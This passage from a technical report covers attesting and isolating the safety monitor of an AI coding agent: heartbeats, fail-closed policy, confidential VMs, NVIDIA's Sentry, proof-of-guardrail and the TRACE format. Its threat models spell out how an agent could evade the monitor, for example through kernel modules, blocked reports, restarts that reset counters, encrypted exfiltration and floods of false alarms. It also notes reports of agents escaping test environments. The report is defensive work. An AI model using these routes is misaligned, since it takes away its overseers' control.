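The overhead depends on how often the program branches. *C-FLAT* (2016) reports an overhead of 0.03% to 0.13% for the controller of a syringe pump, rising in proportion to the number of branches and other jumps. The highest overhead for *OAT* on five embedded programs was 4.5%. Overhead can be much higher for larger programs. *ReCFA* (2021) reports an average of 42.3%, even though its method reduced the number of recorded events by 93.2%.

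*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) measured the largest overheads in interpreters and search-heavy programs, and small ones in numerical code. Tracking a monitor written in Python would therefore add a large overhead. Tracking the classifier's arithmetic would add little, but the record of its execution path would give little information, because a neural network follows almost the same path through its code whatever its weights are.

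Processors have built-in counters of events such as branches, which offer a less exact signal with less overhead. *LightFAt* (2024) reports imperfect accuracy with such counters but an overhead of 1.26%, against 3.2 times for a similar approach. In *HPCCFA* (2026), counters exposed most deviations in one test program but gave "barely any protection" to another, and verification added more time than the program took to run. Control-flow attestation seems most practical for a small compiled program that applies the monitor's rules.

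### When the reports stop

Under MITRE's framework, a missing report counts as a failure. Otherwise, a compromised server might avoid detection by sending no report, without needing to forge a good one.

The framework places the verifier inside the server's protected area or next to it, so that raw kernel memory never leaves. A program called the publisher then sends the verdicts to the relying party, such as the service that issues the agent's repository credentials. Each message carries the signature

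σ = Sign(*sk*_P, *server* || *verdict* || *epoch* || *time*),

where *epoch* is a counter that goes up by one with every message. The relying party rejects any message whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted, so an attacker cannot replay yesterday's PASS. When the relying party asks for the current status directly, it can send a nonce.

These regular signed messages act as heartbeats. If the server sends no evidence within a set time, the publisher automatically issues a FAIL. The framework recommends setting this time to twice the reporting interval, or 120 seconds at the default setting. If the publisher goes silent, the relying party stops trusting the server. A company that randomises the timing of its memory checks can still send heartbeats at regular times, so a long gap between checks does not trigger a FAIL.

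A restart resets the counter to its starting value. The relying party then has to stop trusting the server until it passes a complete new check. Otherwise, a server could restart with a weakened monitor and keep its old credentials.

The publisher could also suppress a FAIL or repeat an old PASS. To make this detectable, the framework also enters the verdicts in a public transparency log, but this exposes the publisher only if someone compares the log with the published verdicts.

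### Combining the results into a verdict

The framework turns the evidence into three verdicts, PASS, ALERT and FAIL:

| Hardware and firmware | Loaded software | Running kernel | Process behaviour | Overall | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | PASS | Maintain trust |
| PASS | PASS | PASS | ALERT | ALERT | Maintain trust and notify the relying party |
| FAIL | Any | Any | Any | FAIL | Revoke trust |
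| Any | FAIL | Any | Any | FAIL | Revoke trust |
| PASS | PASS | FAIL | Any | FAIL | Revoke trust |
| PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | Revoke trust |

The overall verdict is the worst individual verdict, and companies cannot change this rule. If the classifier runs on eight graphics processors and the company requires evidence from them, a failure in any one fails the whole server.

ALERT lets a company observe the monitor's normal behaviour before enforcing a profile. If an agent misbehaves during this period, the profile could include the misbehaviour as normal, so the company should review the profile before relying on it.

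The framework ignores any layer that the company has not switched on. A server without runtime checks can therefore get an overall PASS that does not cover its memory. The framework's reports must disclose which layers are active, and the relying party should read that list along with the verdict.

### Keys, credentials and isolation after a failure

The framework recommends making the server's access depend on its current verdict. A key service releases decryption keys only after a PASS and revokes them after a FAIL. This resembles sealing, except that a remote service makes the decision and can change it later. However, like a TPM, the service cannot take back a key it has already released.

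Credentials that other machines check are easier to withdraw. The framework suggests SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs short-lived identities, and SPIRE, software that issues them. A server with a FAIL gets no new credentials, and the company revokes the old ones or lets them expire. Spina and colleagues recommend that credentials last at most two to three times the checking interval, or 120 to 180 seconds by default.

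These delays add up. Suppose the agent blocks the server's reports just after a heartbeat. The automatic FAIL comes 120 seconds later. If the server renewed a 180-second credential just before the FAIL, and the company waits for credentials to expire instead of revoking them, the agent can use the code repository for five minutes after the last good report. Revoking the credential as soon as the FAIL comes would shorten this to about two minutes.

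*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* reports a test of network isolation on a cluster of servers, with a software TPM that imitated the delays of a real one. The researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. Keylime could detect such a violation in under a second, and cutting the server's encrypted connections took about three seconds in all. With checks 60 seconds apart, the wait for the next check would usually be longer than the response.

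The isolation worked because the other servers stopped accepting the failed server's key. A compromised kernel can ignore a command to end the agent's process, so besides sending that command, the company should block the agent's access at the repository, the network switch and any other system that the server does not control. If the AI model runs elsewhere, the company can also stop it from answering the server's requests.

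Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed server instead of repairing it. The replacement has to pass a full set of checks and gets no keys or credentials from its predecessor. Investigators may want a copy of the failed server's memory before anyone restarts it, since a restart destroys the evidence of an attack that left nothing on the disk.

### Failing closed and failing open

When a check fails or is missing, a system that fails closed stops the agent, and one that fails open lets it continue. Failing closed turns every false alarm into an outage, but failing open leaves the agent running without a monitor that anyone has reason to trust.

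False alarms matter more as checks become more frequent. A server checked once a minute undergoes 1,440 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 were a false alarm, a company with 1,000 servers would see about 14 false alarms a day. False alarms can also arrive together when an operating-system update reaches many servers at once.

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Keylime counts a wrongly reported failure as a successful attack, because systems that act on the result could then fail too. An agent that could not weaken the monitor might still trigger so many alarms that the company switched off the checks.

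Let *q* be the probability that a failed check reflects real tampering, *H* the expected harm from letting the agent continue in that case, and *C* the cost of stopping it. Stopping is the cheaper choice if

*qH* > *C*.

If a halt costs $5,000 and an agent with a disabled monitor could do $1 million of damage, the company should stop the agent whenever *q* is above 0.5%. At Google, most failed checks have come from software rollouts, which suggests that *q* is often low. But *q* also depends on the policy, because attackers who know that a system fails open have a reason to make its checks fail.

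The example server should probably fail closed, because delaying a code change rarely does much harm. Stopping is harder to justify when the AI system controls something that cannot safely halt, such as a chemical process. In that case, the company could hand control to a simpler system or a human operator. A coding agent could likewise keep permission to read files while a person approves each of its other actions, as long as a different machine enforces the restriction.

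If a report is late, checking again before stopping the agent can help, because the cause may be a network fault. A second check does not help when the IMA log contains an unapproved hash, because the hash will still be there.

### Who may override a failed check

Eventually a false alarm will stop urgent work, and someone will want to restart the agent before engineers have found the cause. Without an agreed procedure, that person may add a hash to the approved list or exclude a directory from the checks, and forget to undo the change.

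MITRE's framework has no procedure for emergency overrides, but the company could adapt the quorum it uses for signing rules. Two members of the security team would use keys that the agent cannot reach to sign a statement naming the server, the failed check, the reason for the override, the permitted actions and an expiry time. The agent's developers should not count towards the quorum, because they have an interest in getting the agent running again.

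The relying party would check the signatures and the expiry time before restoring access. The verdict should stay at FAIL, with the override recorded next to it, so that an auditor can distinguish a server that passed from one that regained access through an override.

Such statements belong in a log that administrators cannot rewrite. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) proposes recording every version of the attestation policy and the registration of each TPM's keys in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. An auditor could then check which policy applied when a server passed, and which results to distrust if someone later discovers that an attacker had compromised the registrar.

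Someone could still bypass the procedure by editing the verifier's settings. Spina and colleagues suggest including a hash of those settings in the evidence, as with the monitor's rule file. If the approved list changes and the log contains no matching policy update or signed override, the company should investigate the verifier as well as the server.

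## Running the monitor in hardware separate from the AI system

The monitor and the coding agent on the example server run on the same Linux kernel. The kernel gives each program its memory and processor time, and carries out its file reads and network requests. An agent with administrator rights may be able to load a kernel module that feeds the monitor harmless-looking actions, overwrites the 0.80 in the monitor's memory, or stops the monitor from running.

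Administrators already use the kernel in similar ways for legitimate purposes. *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic* (Finneran, 2026) demonstrates kernel hooks that filter prompts, switch a program to a different AI model and restrict its system calls, all without changing the program's source code or restarting its container. An agent with an administrator's rights could attach such hooks to the monitor.

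The monitor is better protected if it has its own kernel, in a TEE on the same processor, on a separate network processor or on another machine. Putting it in a container doesn't help, because containers share the host's kernel. A kernel module that guards the monitor is also weak protection, since another module could disable or bypass it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) points out. The company should take away the agent's administrator rights, but the agent might regain them through a kernel bug.

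### A confidential virtual machine

Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, an AI safety research institute. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM, which runs ordinary software. The company could run the monitor in a confidential VM and the agent outside it on the same server.

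AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. With SEV-SNP, the monitor's VM starts as follows:

1. The host's hypervisor supplies the VM's initial memory, which usually contains firmware and the hashes of an approved kernel and its start-up settings.
2. A small security processor inside the AMD chip measures each page of this memory and encrypts it with a key for this VM alone.
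3. The security processor fixes the launch measurement, and the VM starts.
4. The firmware hashes the kernel and settings, and refuses to continue if they differ from the approved ones.

In simplified form, the security processor computes

L_i = H(L_{i−1} || H(*page*_i) || *address*_i)

for each page. This resembles the PCR extension rule, but the chip takes the measurements itself, so the host cannot change the firmware without changing the final value L.

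The start-up settings can include the root hash of a dm-verity volume, in which case L also covers the monitor program and the classifier weights. The rule file changes too often for this, so the monitor program can instead check the file's signature and version number at start-up and report the file's hash. TDX also has four registers that software inside the VM can extend with later measurements, much like PCRs.

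While the VM runs, the processor encrypts the VM's memory. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI services, warns that a cloud host can otherwise examine a VM's memory. SEV-SNP also keeps a table of which VM owns each page and blocks the host from writing to the monitor's pages, so an agent that controls the host cannot read or change the 0.80. People with physical access to the memory bus have defeated this kind of protection.

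Programs inside a confidential VM access its memory unencrypted. If the company put the agent and the monitor in the same VM, they would share a kernel again, and the encryption would not isolate them from each other.

### The attestation report and the encrypted connection

The VM can request an attestation report from the security processor at any time. The report contains the launch measurement L, the versions of the chip's security firmware, a setting that shows whether the host may debug the VM, and 64 bytes that the VM's software chooses. The security processor signs the report with a key specific to the chip, and AMD certifies that key, so a verifier has to trust AMD's certificate service.

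The verifier should reject any report that shows that debugging is permitted. A host with debugging access could read and alter the monitor's memory, and L would still match.

As with a TPM, the operator could run a weakened copy of the monitor and forward the verifier's requests to an approved one, here in a confidential VM. To prevent this, the monitor ties the report to its encrypted connection:

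1. The monitor generates a key pair inside the VM and keeps the private half, *sk*_M, there.
2. The verifier sends a nonce *n*.
3. The monitor computes *d* = H(*pk*_M || *n* || *r*), where *r* is the hash of the rule file it has loaded, and places *d* in the 64 bytes.
4. The verifier checks the signature, L and the debugging setting. It then recomputes *d* from *pk*_M, its own nonce and the approved hash for version 42.
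5. The verifier opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end holds *sk*_M.

The weakened copy fails at the last step because it doesn't have *sk*_M. The monitor program, not the chip, computes *r*, so the verifier can rely on *r* only because L shows which program computed it.

Commercial services already use connection binding. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how the AI company runs models in confidential VMs. An Intel attestation service confirms that the VM's evidence is authentic and that the encryption key belongs to that VM, so a customer can check the result before sending any data.

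### Extending the protection to a GPU

The example server's classifier is small enough to run on an ordinary processor inside the confidential VM. A monitor that is a large language model usually needs a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory and firmware.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include a GPU in a TEE. The first is to use a GPU that has its own TEE, such as NVIDIA's H100. It decrypts data only in its private memory, disables debugging during the computation and produces its own attestation reports. The second is to attach a GPU without these features to the processor's TEE, with hardware rules that stop other software from reaching it. This method sends data to the GPU unencrypted, and the white paper describes it as "not airtight".

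With an H100, the verifier receives separate reports from the processor and the GPU. The GPU's report covers its firmware and security settings, but not the classifier weights in its memory, so the program in the confidential VM still has to check those.

Both reports need the same nonce, to show that both devices answered the same request. Otherwise, the operator could pair today's processor report with a GPU report recorded last month, before someone installed old firmware with a known flaw.

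But the shared nonce doesn't show that the two devices are connected. The operator could send the nonce to an uncompromised GPU in another server and run the classifier on a compromised one. The measured software in the confidential VM should therefore fetch the GPU's report R_G itself, check it, and set up an encrypted link to that GPU. It can then compute *d* = H(*pk*_M || *n* || *r* || H(R_G)), which ties the GPU's report to the processor's.

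### What confidential inference costs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much trusted execution environments (TEEs) slow down language models. Running Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in TEEs on Intel processors reduced throughput by less than 10% and raised latency by less than 20%. On H100 GPUs in confidential mode, throughput fell by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

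For most monitors this overhead is small. If a classifier takes 50 milliseconds to score an action, a 20% increase adds 10 milliseconds, while a coding agent often takes several seconds to propose the action. A company that checks every message of a busy chat service would be affected more, because it might need up to a tenth more hardware for its monitors. By comparison, MIRI estimates that a purely mathematical proof of which model produced an output slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

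### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) shows how an AI laboratory might apply these methods to its own models. The company wants to keep users' data and its model weights encrypted except where a program has to process them. The software that runs Claude changes often, so the design avoids relying on most of it.

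A small program called the loader runs in a separate VM and is the only part of the inference server that can decrypt prompts and weights. It sends them to the accelerator (a GPU or a similar chip) and encrypts the results before returning them. The rest of the server can send requests to the loader but cannot read the decrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server that requires review by several engineers.

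A TPM measures the loader's boot process. A keyserver checks the measurements and releases the decryption keys only if the VM is running the approved code with debugging disabled. The keyserver therefore determines which software Anthropic trusts, and the company is exploring having other parties run their own keyservers.

Control of the keys can be a weak point. In their white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account. If the keys are in the cloud provider's key service, the attacker can edit its policy and obtain the decrypted weights without compromising the TEE. A key service inside the TEE avoids this but is harder to build. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until an approved server has to load the weights.

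The design had a significant gap in 2025 because methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not well established. Anthropic therefore planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and hypervisors. This arrangement would protect against an intruder in most of the server's software, but not against a dishonest provider.

Anthropic also suggested that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. The classifier could sign a hash of each prompt it approved, and the loader would reject any prompt without a valid signature. Switching off the classifier would therefore also stop the model. Anthropic presented the design as a sketch of early research and did not commit to building this feature.

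### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA (2026) announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. The platform has two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs on the host and confines the agent. Sentry is a monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network device with its own processors, memory and operating system.

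OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and other programs. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the agent can reach the network only through a supervisor program. OpenShell can also let an agent use a service without giving it the credentials. On the example server, OpenShell could block an upload to an unlisted destination, but it runs on that server and so depends on the server's kernel.

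Sentry is intended to keep working even if the agent escapes the sandbox and takes over the host. According to a later NVIDIA post, Sentry gathers information in two ways. It uses a proxy called DOCA Tower to inspect traffic in both directions between the agent and the outside world. It also examines the host's memory from the DPU, which adds information about the container or small virtual machine where the agent runs.

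An AI-generated summary at the top of that post names the memory-reading component as DOCA Argus. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a deployment guide for the older BlueField-3, describes how Argus can list new processes and network connections and report the SHA-256 hash of each running program and its loaded libraries, without cooperation from the host's software. On the example server, Argus could report a replaced monitor program even if the kernel's own log was false, but a hash of the program would not reveal a threshold changed in memory.

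### The only path to the model

NVIDIA claims that BlueField-4 sits on the node's only path to the model. In the company's design, agents run on Vera processors and the AI models run on separate Vera Rubin systems, so every prompt and response must cross the network. If the agent proposes a forbidden command, Sentry can inspect the model's response before it reaches the server that would run the command. Cutting the connection also stops the agent from getting further instructions from the model.

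The claim depends on how the data centre is wired. For Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, NVIDIA says the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the compute node. Other network devices carry the data that GPUs exchange with each other, under policies that the DPU sets and the host cannot change. The DPU can therefore restrict which machines exchange this data, but it probably does not inspect the contents. Traffic might bypass the DPU if the server has another network card or a management controller with its own network port. The agent could also download a small model and run it on the host's processor, so its prompts would never cross the network.

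Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds and increase agent capacity by up to 20%. Stopping an agent within milliseconds would be much faster than waiting two minutes for missing reports, but Sentry must first recognise a violation. In September, HotHardware found few details behind the containment claim. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect unwanted behaviour, and notes that NVIDIA supplies the hardware for both the agents and the monitor. None of this coverage reports an independent test.

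NVIDIA announced in October that the wider architecture was available. Sentry requires supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), so the example company could probably adopt OpenShell, but not Sentry, on its current server.

A customer who suspects the operator would also need two signed reports about Sentry itself, one covering the software that the DPU loaded at boot and the other covering the policy that Sentry is applying. The AI-generated summaries on NVIDIA's posts mention "attested telemetry" and "verifiable policy", but do not establish which key signs the evidence or whether it covers the boot software and the current policy. OpenShell has a prover that uses formal logic to check which permissions a policy grants. This can help an engineer find a mistake in a policy, but it doesn't prove to a customer that a particular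 server has loaded that policy.

### A separate machine

The company can get much of the same separation without a DPU by running the monitor on a second server. It would configure the network so that the agent's server can reach the AI model and the code repository only through the monitor's server. The second server could have its own TPM, and a verifier could check its boot record, monitor program and rule file by the methods described earlier.

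A small server that runs only the monitor needs fewer programs than the agent's server, so its list of reference values is shorter and false alarms should be rarer. An outside organisation could also run this server, which would help a customer who distrusts the agent's operator. The drawbacks are the cost of the extra machine and a short delay for each action.

The two servers need separate administrator accounts. If the same password works on both, an agent that finds it on the first server can log in to the second and change the threshold there. Crafted commands are still a threat because the monitor has to read them.

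### What the monitor can observe from each position

Moving the monitor away from the agent protects it but usually leaves it with less information.

| Position | Can observe | Can miss | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kernel as the agent | Files, processes and network requests on the server | Whatever an altered kernel hides | The operator, or an agent with administrator rights |
| Confidential VM on the same server | Actions that the host passes to it | Actions that the host carries out without passing them on | The operator, or an agent that controls the host |
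| Network processor | Traffic that crosses it, and parts of the host's memory if it can read them | Some local computation, encrypted content and traffic on other routes | The operator |
| Separate machine | Traffic that the network sends through it | All local computation, encrypted content and traffic on other routes | Whoever runs that machine or the network |

Suppose the agent runs a script that encrypts the server's password file and uploads it in small pieces to a permitted host. A monitor running under the same kernel could record that the script opened the password file, but one on a network processor or a separate machine would receive only encrypted data bound for the permitted host. The separate monitor might have inspected the script when the AI model wrote it, but the script could take its instructions from a file that was already on the server.

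A network monitor can decrypt ordinary web traffic if the company makes it an endpoint of the encrypted connection. DOCA Tower works this way, according to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's post. Decrypting the connection doesn't remove encryption that the agent applied to the file beforehand. Even without decrypting anything, a monitor can see the timing and size of messages, which Cohere's *Security Model* lists among the information its encrypted service does not hide.

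The positions can also interfere with one another. If the company ran the agent in a confidential VM to keep its data secret from the cloud operator, the VM's memory encryption would normally also prevent a network processor from examining the agent's memory.

A monitor in a confidential VM has a different problem, because its messages pass through the host. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the protected program can communicate with the outside world only through a tunnel that the host provides. An agent that controls the host can submit harmless commands for approval but carry out the password upload without submitting it. It can also delay messages or stop the VM. Cohere acknowledges that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart its protected environment.

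Restarting or copying a monitor can weaken it if it relies on remembering earlier actions. Suppose the monitor allows 100 megabytes of uploads a day and keeps the running total in memory. The host could reset the total by restarting the VM after 90 megabytes, or it could run two copies and divide the uploads between them. Each copy would have the approved launch measurement. The monitor should therefore keep the total in a service that the host cannot reset.

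The company can discourage the host from starving or bypassing the monitor by making the agent's access depend on the monitor's signature. For example, the code repository could accept a change only if the monitor in the confidential VM had signed that exact change with *sk*_M. An agent that stopped the monitor would then lose its access to the repository. The agent could still run commands on the local server without approval, so the company should keep valuable files and credentials on machines that also require the monitor's signature.

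## Proving that a particular output passed through the monitor

Suppose the example server's monitor runs in a confidential VM and passes every check at 10:00. At 10:05 the agent uploads a file. The attestation report shows that the approved monitor was running, but the upload could have left the server without passing through the monitor. A customer of an AI service has the same problem, because the operator can run an approved filter on one machine and send answers from another that has none.

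The customer needs evidence about one particular answer. A monitor can provide it by including a hash of the answer in the signed evidence, next to the monitor's measurement.

### Binding an output to a measured program

Signed hardware evidence has room for a short value chosen by the software that requests it. A TPM quote has the field that normally carries the verifier's nonce, and an SEV-SNP report has 64 bytes. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a nonce *n*, the measured program can compute

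*d* = H(H(*x*) || H(*y*) || *n*),

and the hardware signs *d* together with the program's measurement. Anyone who has *x*, *y* and *n* can recompute *d* and so detect a changed answer. Hashing *x* and *y* separately fixes the boundary between them, so nobody can move words from the end of the question to the start of the answer.

The hardware does not check where the output *y* came from, so someone has to read the measured program's source code and confirm that it requests a signature only for outputs that the monitor has checked. The hash should also include the monitor's decision, because otherwise a monitor that only records violations would produce the same evidence as one that blocks them.

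The monitor can request a new hardware signature for every output, or it can have the hardware attest the monitor's public key *pk*_M once and then sign each *d* itself with the private key *sk*_M. Signing with *sk*_M is usually faster, but every signature depends on an attestation that may be hours old. An attacker who steals *sk*_M can sign unchecked outputs until verifiers stop accepting the key.

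### A public guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* applies binding to agents that developers offer online, for example as chatbots. A developer may claim to run a well-known guardrail but skip it or change its settings. Users cannot inspect the agent, because the developer wants to keep its prompts and other details secret. The design therefore separates the public guardrail from the private agent:

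1. The developer loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, into a TEE. The TEE measures the wrapper.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which is not part of the measurement.
3. A user sends a message *x*. The agent works on it, and the wrapper applies the guardrail to the agent's intermediate steps and its answer *y*.
4. The wrapper hashes *x* and *y*, and the TEE signs the hash together with the measurement.
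5. The user checks the signature and its certificate chain, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code, and recomputes the hash.

The user can do the last step offline, without an outside auditor. The developer can update the agent without affecting the measurement, but any change to the guardrail changes the measurement.

However, the agent and the guardrail share the TEE. If the agent could run arbitrary commands there, it might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. The researchers suggest limiting the private part to prompts and other text that cannot execute. A coding agent needs to run commands, so it would have to run them on a different machine.

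The researchers built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and used GPT-5.1 as its language model. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, in which Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys, so users have to trust Amazon. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a local proxy, which applies the guardrail to all inputs, tool calls and outputs. The researchers turned off streaming, in which users receive an answer piece by piece, because complete answers were easier to check.

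They also offered the agent as a Telegram bot, which users could ask to attest an answer. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. This version leaves the user's message, *x*, out of the hash. The proof therefore shows that the guardrail checked the answer, but not which question it answered, so a dishonest developer could reuse a genuine "No" and its proof in reply to someone else. Including *x* in the hash prevents this. A user can then detect an old answer to the same question by adding a random number to the question.

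### Tampering tests, delays and costs

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Alteration | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The answer shown to the user | Hash of the input and output | 100 of 100 |

These results are expected from the cryptography, so they mainly confirm that the researchers implemented the checks correctly. The tests did not include an agent attacking the guardrail from inside the enclave or a developer sending an answer by another route.

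The enclave slowed the system by 25% to 38%, which the researchers attribute to encryption and network proxies:

| Task | With proof-of-guardrail | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Answering messages from the same dataset | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Answering questions from the same dataset | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

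The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. The 2,828 ms average, for example, has a spread of plus or minus 1,663 ms. Producing an attestation took another 98 ms, and checking one took the user about 5 ms. A chatbot's users would hardly notice the extra tenth of a second, but a coding agent that needed a separate attestation for each of 100 actions would wait about ten seconds in total.

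The enclave ran on a rented server that costs $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run OpenClaw without a TEE ($0.0104 per hour). The enclave needs the larger server because it keeps all its software in memory, including a Linux kernel. The difference is only about 18 cents an hour, or roughly $130 a month, and the percentage increase would probably be smaller for a company whose agent already needs a large server.

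### A classifier outside the enclave

Llama Guard 3, the 8-billion-parameter safety classifier in these tests, ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent it each text through OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to hosted models. The measurement therefore covered the code that made the request but not the classifier's weights. If the host had replaced the classifier with one that labelled every text safe, all the proofs would still have passed.

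IMA has the same limitation when a monitor calls a hosted classifier. The wrapper can require a particular certificate from the outside service, which shows that the request reached the right company, but not which weights that company used. The researchers let each verifier decide whether to trust the services. Loki, the fact-checking guardrail, also searches the web, so its verdicts depend on what the search returns.

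To produce proofs that cover the classifier, the company would have to run it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and include the hash of its weights in the evidence. A classifier the size of Llama Guard 3 would probably need a TEE that includes a GPU.

### Binding an action record to a TPM quote

Sokolov binds outputs to a TPM quote instead. The experiment starts with an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. Software hashes the outcome, combines the hash with the verifier's nonce and puts the result in the quote's nonce field. One register, PCR 3, holds a value that represents the AI model. Sokolov tried four cases:

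| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved PCR values and a new nonce | Attested |
| A different model digest in PCR 3 | Contested |
| An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected before any verdict |

The scheme pairs its verdict on the machine with a verdict on the action, either Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. If the action is Authorised but the machine is Contested, the action's record is in order but the machine was not running what the operator claimed. Six of the nine possible pairs remain untested because Sokolov wrote the sample record with an action that was always authorised.

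Because the TPM was emulated, the experiment tests only the protocol. The model digest was a stand-in for the hash of a real model's weights, and the action record was synthetic. The verifier program checked the signature, the nonce and the PCR values, but not the manufacturer's certificates. Sokolov states these limits and proposes a study with real hardware and a measured model as the next step.

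Even a quote from a real TPM would not tie an outcome to the monitor, because any program that is allowed to use the attestation key can request a quote with a value of its choice in the nonce field. An agent with administrator rights could upload a file without the monitor's approval, hash the outcome itself, put the hash in that field and obtain a genuine quote with approved PCR values. The quote would tie the outcome only to the state of the machine. On the example server, a signature made with *sk*_M would be better evidence, because that key is available only inside the monitor's confidential VM.

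Sokolov also considers randomness in language models. Their output is often partly random, so an auditor who reruns the model on the recorded input may get a different output. The binding still shows which outcome accompanied which machine state, but the auditor cannot independently confirm that the model produced that outcome. Confirming this would require the attested state to include the model's sampling settings and the state of its random number generator. Even then, small differences in the order of parallel calculations can change the result.

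A monitor's decisions are easier to reproduce because its rules and classifier normally involve no random choices. An auditor with the recorded action, version 42 of the rule file and the approved weights could run the check again and compare the two decisions, which should differ only if the score is very close to 0.80.

### The TRACE specification

When companies build such evidence in different formats, auditors need separate software to check each one. Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for a common format. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it had received TRACE from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software. The foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi with developing the specification.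 TII (2026) lists Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. According to OPAQUE (2026), its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work.

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on the main download site for Python software, gives a sample record and the standards behind it. The main parts are:

| Part of the record | Content | Related standard |
|---|---|---|
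| Envelope | The signed token that holds the other parts | EAT, an IETF format for attestation claims |
| Subject | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and weights digest | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for listing software components |
| Runtime | The type of TEE and its measurement | |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the monitor enforces them | |
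| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and their number | MCP and A2A, protocols that agents use to reach tools and other agents |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and its digest | SLSA, a framework for build records |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result | EAR, a draft IETF format for such results |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public log | SCITT, an IETF design for transparency logs |

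The sample record also lists the data's sensitivity as confidential. On the example server, the policy hash would identify version 42 of the rule file.

TRACE's reference software, cMCP, is a gateway that can run inside a TEE. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which allows, blocks or redacts each one according to the rules. It adds every call and decision to a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. At the end of a session, the gateway signs a record with a key that stays in the TEE. Siddique (2026) says in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the operator can also configure the gateway to produce a record for each call.

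Siddique says a record currently covers only the gateway. It shows which tools the agent called, how the gateway decided each call and which rules it had loaded. The tool's own server is outside the TEE, so the record does not confirm what a database did with a request. The sample record contains a weights digest for a model made by Anthropic, but a gateway that only handles tool calls never has the weights. Unless the model's host provides evidence, the verifier has to take the digest on trust. Mboizi (2026) adds in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that TRACE does not record a model's chain of thought, so a company that monitors the reasoning would need separate records.

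Some of the gateway's settings greatly weaken the evidence. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a guide to the software, describes an advisory mode in which the gateway logs forbidden calls but still forwards them, and a silent mode in which it neither logs nor blocks them. In software mode, the gateway signs records without any hardware proof. In the earlier version described in PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the gateway falls back to software mode when it finds no suitable hardware. The newer version refuses to start in that case unless the operator has explicitly chosen software mode. A relying party should check the runtime and policy parts of every record and reject any signed in advisory, silent or software mode.

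Siddique reports that the project tested its own verifier on genuine evidence from an AMD confidential VM on Microsoft's cloud and an Intel one on Google's. It had not yet done the same with evidence from a TPM, and in July it was still working on entering records in a public log. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which may indicate interest but not security. Neither the foundation nor OPAQUE reports a test by an independent group.

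It is also unclear which organization hosts the technical work. The announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

### 97 valid records for 100 actions

Suppose the agent carried out 100 actions, and an auditor receives records for only 97 of them. Every signature is valid, every hash matches and every record shows that the monitor permitted the action. The auditor has good evidence about those 97 actions, but none about the other three.

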